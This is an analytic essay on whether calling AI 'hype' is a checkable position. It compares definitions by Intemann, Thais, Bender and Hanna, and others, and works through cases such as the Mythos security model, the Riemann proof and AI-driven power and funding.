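# Whether calling AI "hype" is a position, and what an argument that AI is overhyped must show

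## What people mean by "AI hype"

"AI hype" is a common name for exaggerated or promotional talk about artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists, researchers, investors and campaigners use it to describe company announcements, news coverage, forecasts of an economic revolution and, often, warnings that AI could end in catastrophe. They may call a particular claim about AI hype, or AI as a whole. Most people who make this charge are critics who think that companies and the press overstate what AI can do or what effects it will have. Defenders think that the reported progress is largely real. Much of the dispute is about evidence, but some of it comes from a disagreement, which neither side usually spells out, about what the charge asserts and whether it asserts anything.

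In the summer of 2026, AI companies publicised models that could find security holes in software and models that had made breakthroughs in mathematics, and the press covered both widely. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are long-standing critics of the industry. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'Superintelligence' Near?"), an essay for MIT Technology Review, they told readers not to fall for the companies' hype. They argued that the hacking incidents resulted from inadequate security, and that the mathematics turned out to be less new than it looked once experts had examined it. They also objected to the phrase "runaway model" because it lets a company shift responsibility onto its product.

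The remarks about security and mathematics are factual claims that someone could check against the incident records and the earlier mathematical literature. The objection to "runaway model" concerns what the phrase does for the company, so it could be correct even if the models were exactly as capable as the companies said. The word "hype" adds a warning tone that a reader can pick up without following the argument. A reader can accept one of these parts and reject another. If Gebru and Bender are right about the security, weak defences explain why a break-in was possible, but not how much skill the model needed to carry it out, which was presumably what the companies were advertising.

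### Three uses of the word

Sometimes "hype" only means that people are talking about something a lot. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, describes editing a collection of journal articles on the ethics of AI hype, which began with sorting out the senses of the word. One was the amount and energy of media coverage. Researchers can measure hype in this sense. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026), a study of elite American newspapers, examined both the number of articles and their "hype language". The two need separate study because a newspaper can print many sober articles. Heavy coverage may also be in proportion to events. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, a few months after its release (Bareis, 2026, *Ask Me Anything*), and writing about it every day that winter was not in itself exaggeration.

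More often, "hype" means exaggerated promotion. Duarte, who has worked in technology start-ups, accepts that new ventures need some excitement but worries about hype in this sense. Duarte argues that promoters cross a line when they misrepresent what a system can do, and that the public will struggle to notice because few people know much about AI. However, either promotion or exaggeration can occur without the other, and the reception of the Riemann proof is a good example.

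On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. He published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the next day two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity". This complaint is about promotion, so a correct proof doesn't refute it.

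In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but criticized how people exaggerated it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, objected that many people on social media thought AI had solved the problem alone, when Alpöge had guided the work for months. Marcus also doubted that the proof was very useful or innovative, and mentioned its length of 250,000 pages. A day later Alpöge admitted that this figure had been a joke and that the true length was nearer 60,000, so Marcus's criticism rested partly on a false number. Someone who called this episode "hype" could mean the result itself, even though it was correct, the publicity the company gained from it, or the exaggeration on social media.

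Bareis, who studies communication, defines hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and pass around an exaggerated and implausible promise of value. On his view, nobody can produce hype without an audience of users and journalists to spread it. He adds that "hypers" are not exactly liars. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, and concludes that the categories of truth and falsehood do not capture hype. This seems only half right. Indifference to truth may well explain how hype spreads, but Bareis's definition includes the word "implausible", so anyone who applies it to a particular promise still has to show that the promise is implausible.

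People also use "hype" as an accusation that ends a discussion. In September 2026 the investor Michael Burry accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fears about AI to build hype before they sold shares to the public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026). This allegation about motive might be true even if the fears are well founded, because a company can profit from a correct warning. But once the discussion turns to motive, evidence about the risk can't answer the accusation. *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, by an academic who writes as profbachman, describes something similar among colleagues, with frequent calls to resist AI hype in circles where there was little of it. Calling something hype there mostly shows which side the speaker is on.

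Researchers who study hype have tried to divide it into finer categories. *Can't stop the hype* (Kotliar, 2025) proposes the STATE typology, which distinguishes five types of AI hype, and offers six rules of thumb for finding and examining it. Kotliar argues that much of what people know about the "revolutions" AI has supposedly brought about comes from sensational journalism and advertising. Empirical studies should therefore ask what happened in, say, a hospital or an office, and separately what part hype played in it, since hype can change how people behave even where the technology has changed little. If hype comes in several types, a critic who calls AI overhyped needs to say which type they mean.

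In *VET*, Morris (2026) classifies talk about AI by valence (whether the speaker presents AI as good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is heading). Morris treats Hype as one of four common narratives, along with Doom, Denial and Normalcy, and argues that each exaggerates something about AI's present state or likely development. So someone who describes AI systems as less able than the evidence shows makes the same kind of mistake as someone who overstates their abilities.

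### What "AI" refers to

The "AI" in "AI hype" causes as much trouble as the "hype". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that people use "AI" to mean computational methods, individual models, software products, a research programme, the whole infrastructure of companies and data centres, and future systems that nobody has built. Speakers switch between these meanings without saying so, and a charge of hype that is true of one may be false of another. A chatbot sold to schools may be much worse than advertised while the underlying model performs as its developers reported, and investors may be overpaying for the industry at the same time.

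Luccioni and LaCroix separate three problems that are easy to run together:

- *Referential indeterminacy*: there is no single class of objects that "AI" consistently picks out.
- *Conceptual indeterminacy*: there is no agreed set of conditions that a thing must meet to count as AI.
- *Ontological indeterminacy*: there may be no unified kind of technology behind the word at all, only a collection that history, institutions and commerce have put together.

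None of the three entails the others. Calling a product "AI" also praises it by suggesting that it is sophisticated, perhaps even intelligent. Luccioni and LaCroix think the term keeps this rhetorical force even when it is unclear what it refers to. They also conclude that protesters who attack "AI" as one autonomous thing help build up the picture companies promote of AI as a single powerful agent.

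The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* uses a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who liken the word "AI" to "vehicle" in a language with no other word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. Debates in that language about the cost or safety of vehicles would be hopeless. But a vague general word does no harm where the context settles what it covers, as when a city counts the vehicles that cross a bridge. The systems called AI are also less separate than they were. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation, transcription and face matching, and insists that they are separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of the systems on the list, but a single general-purpose language model now translates, writes code and helps to prove theorems, so evidence about one such model can bear on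 many uses.

A dispute over encryption in late 2026 shows how much it matters what "hype" refers to. After a week of rumours that AI had broken the codes that protect the internet, Anthropic published mathematical research. Walsh (2026) replied on December 1, in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, that the research only described how quantum computers that do not yet exist might attack two post-quantum standards, encryption methods meant to withstand such machines. Walsh said it had not broken RSA, an older and widely used method, or anything else in use. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that four days later the AI laboratories confirmed flaws in important encryption and said they were working with the US government on them. Unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say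 their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). The companies saw no immediate danger to the public but recommended a faster move to post-quantum encryption.

Walsh's description of the published research may be completely accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the unreleased models had found. The headline dismissed the whole "scare", including those unreleased findings. The people who expected encryption to collapse that week were also wrong.

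### The charge before the word

Critics accused AI researchers of overpromising long before "AI hype" was a set phrase. Bender and Hanna say in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* that hype is as old as AI research, which is usually said to have begun with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender regards even the name "artificial intelligence" as marketing, because John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would group diverse problems together and appeal to a funder.

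In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus observed that work on chess, translation and problem-solving had begun with quick successes and then stalled, and he compared the researchers to alchemists who took some early results for a sign that gold was near. He also argued that people rely on abilities that digital computers could not reproduce, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the inessential, so real progress would need a different sort of machine. Dreyfus was right about the prediction, which failed, but wrong about the limits of digital computers, at least in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the reigning world champion,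 Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A critic who shows that a claim goes beyond the current evidence still needs separate evidence to support a judgement about what will happen next.

In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field and found that its results fell disappointingly short of researchers' earlier hopes. He also gave a technical reason, the "combinatorial explosion": the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. In the United States, the ALPAC committee had reached a similarly discouraging view of machine translation in 1966. Bender notes that governments in both countries cut funding after these reports, and that such periods came to be known as "AI winters". She adds that the name reflects the point of view of the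 field's supporters, and that research on particular tasks continued through the winters, often under other names. A winter is evidence that funders were disappointed, but neither a fall nor a rise in funding measures how much the programs could do.

Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, made the complaint in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). He mocked colleagues for "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a part of a program UNDERSTAND and then half believing that it understood. He proposed giving the part a meaningless name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. The test is fair because renaming the part doesn't change the program's performance, so if the program still looks impressive, the name wasn't the reason. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) extends the worry to the public, arguing that words such as "think"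 and "reason" lead audiences to infer abilities that the systems lack.

### Position, stance and burden of proof

Three terms help clarify what people mean when they call AI "hype". A position is a view about the world that some possible evidence would count against. A stance is an attitude, a commitment or a way of approaching a subject, and is neither true nor false. Morris calls the four narratives "stances", but they are at least partly positions in this sense, since each can exaggerate. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, together with the default view that stands if nobody supplies any.

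Lighthill clearly held a position, since better results would have counted against it. Many present-day charges of hype are harder to classify, and there are three main views of what they express.

On the exaggeration view, calling a claim hype means saying that it goes beyond the evidence, which others can check. The philosopher Kristen Intemann defends a version of this view. On the power view, accuracy is largely irrelevant. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem because it entrenches the AI industry, whether or not it misdescribes the technology. Liberal Currents' *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* likewise locates the problem in "who and what it's useful for". This is still a position, but it concerns money and influence, so test scores alone could not settle it. On the attitude view, a person who says "hype" is often expressing distrust or a refusal to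 be impressed rather than making a claim.

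## The view that hype is exaggeration that can be checked

The healthcare software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers who audited the tool found that it missed most sepsis cases and raised many false alarms. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) uses this case to illustrate the dangers of AI hype. The charge of hype here is factual, because readers can check it by comparing Epic's performance claims with the audit. It would have been false if the tool had caught nearly every case.

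On the exaggeration view, all charges of hype work like this, even if most are harder to settle. This fits how people argue. Someone who calls a claim hype usually gives reasons, such as a failed audit or a misreported trial, and listeners take the charge less seriously if those reasons turn out to be wrong. That would be odd if the speaker had only expressed distaste. But anyone who holds this view has to say what counts as exaggeration, because almost every scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A trial on a few hundred patients, for example, supports a prediction about millions of others. They also have to explain how something can be hype without containing a false sentence.

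### Hype without a false sentence

Intemann, in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2022), starts from the aims of science communication. It should be accurate and understandable, give people the information they need for their own predictions and decisions, arouse interest, and build trust. These aims can conflict, and hype occurs when someone sacrifices the other aims to generate enthusiasm. On her definition, a piece of communication is hype if it exaggerates the benefits of a theory, treatment or technology, or the evidence for those benefits, and in doing so either obscures the risks or invites inferences that the evidence so far doesn't warrant. The exaggeration can be open or implicit.

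Intemann's main example is a Washington Post story from June 2016, which reported that a stem-cell experiment had "stunned" Stanford researchers and helped a stroke patient walk. The experiment had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and the researchers had designed it only to test safety. The article mentioned the small number of patients and the experiment's limited purpose. The lead researcher warned against "overselling" the results but also described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. Both the article and the published study stressed that the procedure was safe, although six of the eighteen patients had serious adverse effects. The researchers judged that the treatment had "definitely" caused one patient's subdural haematoma, a bleed between the skull and the brain.

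Nobody invented any data, and a fact-checker going through the article line by line might have passed nearly all of it. Yet a reader without medical training would probably conclude that stem cells help people recover from strokes, which a trial of this kind can't show. Intemann concedes that the headline may have been false, since "helped" implies that the treatment caused the recovery. Her example of platelet-rich plasma is clearer. Newspapers ran many stories about athletes and celebrities who had it injected for sports injuries and said it worked. Most of the stories didn't claim scientific evidence for the treatment, but they left out that several clinical trials had tested it and that there was little evidence of a benefit.

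Anyone who calls a claim hype has to show what the audience is likely to infer from it and that the evidence doesn't support that inference. Both are empirical questions, but critics tend to argue only about the evidence and take the audience's inference for granted. The speaker's intent doesn't matter, because hype can come from an honest scientist or a journalist in a hurry. Intemann separates hype from fraud for this reason, and mentions Theranos, the blood-testing company that fabricated claims about what its machines could do. Rules against misconduct already cover fraud of that kind.

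Intemann counts an exaggeration as hype only if it is inappropriate, which depends on two value judgements: which aims of communication matter most for the audience, and how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. A researcher who stresses a project's promise in a grant application is writing for experts who can discount it, but the same emphasis in a newspaper could mislead readers. Two people who agree on all the evidence might therefore disagree about whether something is hype.

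A charge of hype is still more than an attitude, because it can be right or wrong once the standard is stated. Whether a bridge is unsafe also depends on how much risk is acceptable, but engineers can still find out whether it meets a given standard. People who call AI claims hype rarely state their standard, so it can be hard to tell whether an opponent disputes their facts or their threshold.

Several studies have measured hype more simply, by counting how often the press mentions benefits and how often it mentions risks. Intemann thinks this method is unreliable. Coverage that mostly describes benefits may be fair if the benefits are large and well supported and the risks are small, and balanced coverage may still mislead. In a study of North American articles on the gene-editing method CRISPR, 61.4% discussed risks or uncertainties, and the researchers did not conclude that the press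 was hyping it. But many of the articles raised speculative concerns about "designer babies", when unintended edits to the genome were a more pressing problem. And 83% discussed medicine, although uses in agriculture were likely to arrive sooner. Similarly, a news story could balance a company's promise to cure disease with a warning about robot armies and be wrong about both.

### Exaggerated dangers

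In 1995 American news agencies reported that people who took calcium channel blockers for high blood pressure might be increasing their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The figure was correct, but the reports left out that the danger was mainly to patients who already had heart disease, and that the studies were of short-acting versions of the drugs at higher than normal doses. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. Other scholars have called this hype, but Intemann calls it alarmism, meaning inappropriate exaggeration of risks or uncertainties.

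Intemann treats alarmism as an error parallel to hype because it misleads people in the same way and can damage trust as much. She names it separately because the speaker wants to encourage caution, not enthusiasm, and because a warning may need less evidence than a promise. Her example is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who noticed in 1998 that the eggs of her laboratory mice were deteriorating. The wrong detergent had made the mice's plastic cages and bottles leak BPA, a chemical also found in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public on very limited evidence, and the plastics industry accused her of alarmism. Intemann argues that Hunt was not guilty of it if even limited evidence of harm to babies justifies a warning.

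A critic therefore can't show that warnings about AI are alarmist just by pointing out that the evidence for them is thin. The critic must also argue that the evidence is too thin to justify the proposed response. Alarmism in Intemann's sense includes exaggerating uncertainty, so it also covers critics who try to make people wary of a model by playing down good evidence of what it can do.

### Claims that nobody has tested

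Thais, who works on data science at Columbia University, sets a much stricter standard, under which AI hype is any performance claim, "capability narrative" or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, with a precise description of what the researchers measured. Theoretical support means a statistical or mathematical proof.

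Unlike Intemann's definition, Thais's doesn't require any exaggeration or any effect on an audience. It counts true claims as hype if nobody has tested them. Suppose a developer says that a new model translates Polish contracts accurately, and a good trial later confirms it. The statement stops being hype after the trial, although neither the model nor the statement has changed. Thais puts the burden of proof on developers, and the definition may be a sensible rule for what they should publish, but it is too broad as an account of what people mean by "hype". Most people who hear that a claim is hype will conclude that it is false or at least unlikely, when on this definition they have learned only that the proof is missing. By Intemann's standard, a critic who used Thais's definition without explaining it would invite an unwarranted inference.

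Self-driving cars, which Thais calls perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology, show both the use and the limits of the strict definition. In 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said of them that "we can realize this vision right now". There was no good evidence for this at the time, so the charge of hype is fair. But in 2024 Thais wrote, citing a source from 2019, that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were still beyond the immediate horizon. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. This doesn't vindicate Huang, but it shows that a claim that is unsupported when made may become true fairly soon, and that a pessimistic "capability narrative" needs up-to-date evidence as much as an optimistic one does.

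### Words with two meanings

Thais's demand for precise language addresses exaggeration that is easy to miss. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on a test called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Researchers later traced its performance to statistical cues in the questions that had nothing to do with following an argument. The score was accurate, but anyone who relied on the test's name would have wrongly concluded that BERT could follow arguments.

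In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call a related practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Glosslighting means using a word that has both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one, so that the audience hears the everyday meaning but the speaker can fall back on the technical one if anybody objects. Their best example is "reasoning". In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper that popularised the method left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports credited the method with better "reasoning capabilities", and one model had a setting called "enable thinking" that made it write longer answers.

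LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni hold researchers and companies responsible for this misunderstanding because it was foreseeable and benefits them, without claiming that anyone planned it. They think a disclaimer or scare quotes don't remove that responsibility. They accept some metaphors. Psychology, computer science and neuroscience all benefited from sharing terms like "reward" and "learning", because for a long time the people using them were mostly experts who knew their limits. The same words can also make AI sound more frightening than it is, so glosslighting feeds panic as well as enthusiasm.

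This explains how a company could exaggerate without saying anything false, and it fits Intemann's idea of an unwarranted inference. But the audience has been misled only if the everyday meaning doesn't fit the system, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* mostly assumes that it doesn't. For example, the paper describes an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats. That description is accurate, but it would apply equally to a loop that accomplished nothing and to one that found a proof of a famous conjecture. To know whether "reasoning" is an exaggeration, one has to say what ordinary reasoning involves and then test the system for it. BERT failed such a test, but the charge is much harder to make against a model that helps to produce a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

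### Hype as a con

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make the charge at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). Hanna is a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. She and Bender host a podcast that ridicules examples of AI hype. They define hype as the aggrandisement of something that consumers supposedly must buy or invest in at once or miss out. They write that AI is "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets".

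Bender and Hanna's tone is scornful, but much of their argument is factual. They advise people to drop the word "AI" and ask what exactly a product automates: decisions about people, classification, recommendations, transcription and translation, or the production of text and images. They accept that some of these products work. They say that spell-checkers and the software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need attention are well tested and built for a clear purpose. This matters to whether they hold a position, because it means that good test results can exempt a product from their criticism.

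In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Bender turned the approach into questions anyone can ask. What goes into the system, and what comes out? Could the output be worked out from the input? A recording of speech contains enough information for a transcript, but a photograph of a face can't reveal whether someone is a criminal, since "criminal" is a social category. How did the developers evaluate the system, and does the evaluation match the use the buyer has in mind? These questions all have factual answers. Bender also asks who benefits, who might be harmed and what those people could do about it, and the answers could be grounds for objecting to a product even if it works perfectly.

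Some of the book is harder to test. Bender and Hanna say that sellers use the term "AI" to suggest that a product can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". If "intrinsically" means that no machine could ever do them, then no performance by a machine would count against the claim, because a critic could always say the task had not needed judgement after all. The nicknames they recommend in place of "AI", such as "mathy maths", have the same fault as "reasoning". They literally describe the mathematics inside the system, but they suggest it can't do much.

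Bender and Hanna also count predictions of catastrophe as hype. At a United States Senate forum in late 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity, and the answers reportedly ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say that such numbers come from fantasy, make the companies' products look powerful, and distract from harms such as the arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police misidentified using face-recognition software. The spread of answers is a good reason to distrust any single number, but neither the spread nor the existence of other harms shows that the risk is negligible. On Intemann's account this would be a charge of alarmism, and Bender and Hanna would have to show that the warnings went further than the evidence justified, given what was at stake.

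### A dispute over one model

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, which an author called James posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, is a good example of the exaggeration view. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of them worry about advanced AI. James accepted that language models had improved significantly but thought the community believed too much of what AI companies said, and made three complaints.

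- *Readers treat advertising as fact.* A model release is a bid for customers and investors. James's main target was an enthusiastic account by the podcaster Rob Wiblin of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company was holding back from general release because it was so good at finding security holes. James objected, among other things, that Wiblin had repeated a striking success rate against the Firefox browser without saying how artificial the test was.
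- *Readers take benchmarks at face value.* Few developers have shown that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and the answers often leak into the training data.
- *Readers ignore negative results.* Models often pick up superficial patterns that fail on slightly different problems, and the steps they write out may not reflect how they reached an answer. One new Claude model had got worse at a test that hides relevant passages among distractors in long documents. Anthropic replied that people don't use long documents that way.

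All three complaints are specific enough to investigate, and a commenter soon challenged one of James's supporting points. Wiblin had forecast that Mythos could push Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and James had called this unexplained and like "pure marketing". The commenter pointed out that the revenue rate had just gone from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, so one more tripling would bring it close to $100 billion, and later added that Wiblin had explained the estimate in the podcast. The forecast therefore had a stated basis, though it may still have been bad, since trends like that seldom last.

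In the most probing reply, a commenter argued that James applied "more rigour to the bullish case than the bearish one". To show that Mythos was less special than it seemed, James had cited an "independent analysis" in which small open models found many of the same security holes. The analysis came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding such holes. AISLE therefore had an interest in the result, and its analysis is open to the same charge of advertising as a company's announcement about its own model. According to the commenter, AISLE had also given the models selected pieces of code and had not reported how often they raised false alarms. The commenter added that confident arguments about the "fundamental limits" of language models had a poor track record, and that it was unclear what research would convince James that the excitement was reasonable.

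None of this refutes the three complaints, which could all be correct even if James had been careless about AISLE. But the last objection is serious for anyone who says that hype is a factual matter, because a factual claim should come with some idea of what would count against it. *Against Credulous AI Hype* only hints at what would count against its claims. James suspected that machine learning might come to handle "any task with known solutions" without leading to superintelligence, which suggests that success on problems without known solutions would count more against his view. On that reading, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seven months later is evidence against James's pessimism about current methods, although it doesn't establish that superintelligence is near.

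Other participants brought new evidence over the following months. One commenter who sided with James argued that Mythos owed much of its success to the software around the model and to Anthropic's spending on computing, and predicted that others would soon get similar results from models already on sale. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, AISLE's system found five officially catalogued vulnerabilities and Mythos found one. Mythos examined curl second, when the easier vulnerabilities might already have been gone, but AISLE's founder, who disclosed the connection, reported that the company found six more after Mythos had finished. In Mythos's favor, the internet company Cloudflare reported that other models found a fair number of the same bugs but, unlike Mythos, did not get as far as combining them into a working attack.

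By then the question of whether Mythos was overhyped had become two more useful questions, about how well it found bugs and how well it exploited them. Its ability to find bugs was less exceptional than the first reports implied, at least on this evidence, but its ability to exploit them was a real advance. The commenter accepted the second point and admitted to having overstated the case, but concluded that whether something is hyped is "pretty subjective". The commenter thought the two sides could probably agree on how much progress there had been, "just not what word to use to describe it".

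## The view that hype is a source of power, whether or not it is accurate

Some critics would say that the Mythos dispute, which was about how good the model was, addressed the less important question. Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang describe AI hype as speculative talk, led by the industry, that portrays AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Most accounts object that such talk is inaccurate and recommend teaching people more about AI. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green think the real harm is "AI entrenchment", in which the AI industry accumulates power and resources, AI spreads rapidly through other sectors, and the public has no democratic say over where the technology is going.

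On this view, a promise can do harm even if it comes true. Suppose a company correctly tells a government that its software will process benefit claims faster than the current staff, and the government signs a ten-year contract without consulting anyone who receives benefits. The company now controls part of a public service and the claimants have lost influence over it, a problem that testing the software's speed wouldn't address.

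### Teaching people about AI or fighting the industry

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green recommend "contestation" instead of literacy, which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and building enough collective power to pursue other plans for it. They offer tactics taken from existing movements. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes a public database of such efforts, including lawsuits, worker organising and community campaigns. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* similarly advises campaigners to start from people's own experiences with AI and connect the harms to the unchecked power of large technology companies.

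Literacy and contestation can be combined. Luccioni and LaCroix, who also worry about corporate power, propose better technical literacy alongside regulation, accountability and democratic input. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Bareis described a "hype literacy" course for journalists that his group is preparing with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. He would also like an observatory to warn policymakers about expectations with no empirical basis. Bareis and his colleagues study hype as a form of power, but the observatory would have to compare promises with evidence, as the exaggeration view requires.

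Campaigners need that evidence too. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that when people challenge an institution's AI systems, the institution often begins by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. It therefore advises campaigners to document systematically what a system does and who is behind it. It also warns that a campaign confined to technical debate may accept the institution's justifications, and that institutions that lose in court often delay the changes or make only some of them. Facts about performance therefore rarely win such a dispute alone, but it is hard to see how campaigners could do without them. Even undermining a promoter's legitimacy is much easier when campaigners can show that earlier promises failed.

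### When a poor system is good enough

In their 2025 essay in Liberal Currents, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer define AI hype in the ordinary way, as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Calling something hype is therefore, they write, "a technical claim about feasibility or factuality". They accept that there is plenty of hype and that it is worth correcting, but they object that a technical claim leaves out who uses a system and for what purpose.

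One of their examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to help cancel the visas of non-citizens whose speech conflicts with the government's foreign policy. The system will certainly make mistakes, such as flagging people who don't hold student visas or whose posts were about something else. A critic of hype would point to those mistakes. Blix and Glimmer reason instead from the government's aims, which they take to be more deportations and less speech of certain kinds. They quote the journalist Sophia Goodfriend: "Where AI falters technically, it delivers ideologically". A false match can still lead to a cancelled visa, which serves the first aim. It also discourages speech, because people who see others caught for no clear reason think they could be next and keep quiet. For both aims, the programme has to reach many people but doesn't have to be very accurate.

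In the original version of the essay, Blix and Glimmer support this with two cases. Immigration agents came to arrest Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway. The government also deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia illegally and at first refused to bring him back. They infer that the "mistake" was part of the agenda all along. The cases do show that the government was unwilling to correct itself, but officials also defend errors because they don't want to admit them. Blix and Glimmer do not say that an AI system picked out either man.

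There is also a limit to how inaccurate such a system can be and still intimidate people. If it flagged people at random, someone who deleted every political post would be in as much danger as before and would have no reason to keep quiet. Fear silences people only if they think silence offers some protection, so the system has to flag its real targets more often than everyone else, or at least appear to. Blix and Glimmer are probably right that intimidation needs much less accuracy than vendors promise. How much less is an empirical question, and the answer would help predict how far the tool will reach.

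Their argument about wages relies on supply and demand. They agree with Bender and Hanna that predictions of AI "employees" are advertising, but they point out that the advertising is aimed at investors and employers. Workers hear the same words as a threat, much like a compulsory meeting about the dangers of joining a union. If employers have a possible substitute for workers, the price of labour falls, even if the substitute is worse. People buy IKEA furniture because it is cheap, even though it may not survive a second move. Similarly, a clinic might have one licensed therapist oversee ten chat windows, or a firm might hire programmers with a few weeks' training in prompting and pay them as unskilled labour. Wages would then fall even though the AI was mediocre and the sales pitch exaggerated.

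This argument combines threatened replacement with actual replacement. If employers threaten to replace people with AI that couldn't do the job, a union that can prove this gains a bargaining advantage, so deflating the hype would help workers. Exposing the exaggeration helps much less if employers can sell a cheaper AI-assisted service, but then the AI has to be good enough for customers to accept. Blix and Glimmer also expect cheap, lower-quality work and "not full automation", which is a forecast about what AI will be able to do. AI could eliminate wages by doing whole jobs or raise them by making workers more productive, so labour-market data would be needed to show which effect is larger.

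### How promises raise money

In December 2023 Politico asked Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, which technology trend was most overhyped. According to Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*, Whittaker named none and said that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype". Venture capitalists fund young companies that have little or no profit, hoping a few will grow enormously. They can't judge such companies by their results, so they have to rely partly on a story about the future.

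Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops this view into a theory of "deep hype" in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype is short-lived excitement about a product, often followed by disappointment. Deep hype is a long-term promise to transform civilisation, set so vaguely in the future that people can hardly verify it now. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. The promise of AGI has raised billions of dollars. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up at the time.

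Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps promoters because they can find a new purpose for a "general" technology after a disappointment and keep their investors, whereas a narrowly defined product like insulin is hard to rescue if it fails.

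The dates are flexible too. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and in 2025 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. However, a promise with a date is less deep than the theory suggests, because people can check it when the date arrives. The lack of a definition of AGI is a bigger obstacle to checking than the flexible dates. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a criterion of at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that, but a company could meet it without building anything that most people would call general intelligence.

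The theory draws on sociological research into how promises affect people before anyone knows whether they are true. Harro van Lente, a pioneer of this research, described how a promise becomes a requirement once funders accept it, and researchers must then deliver what they had only suggested. Shared expectations also let people coordinate. A chip maker builds a factory because it expects AI laboratories to buy the chips, and a laboratory plans a larger model because it expects the chips to exist. Each commitment makes the other more reasonable, although nobody has proved the original forecast. The result may be a bubble or a useful industry, so a sociologist can study the process without first deciding whether the promise is true. Marché Arends, a journalist who took part in the interview with Hendrix, said that activists also use hype all the time to mobilise communities.

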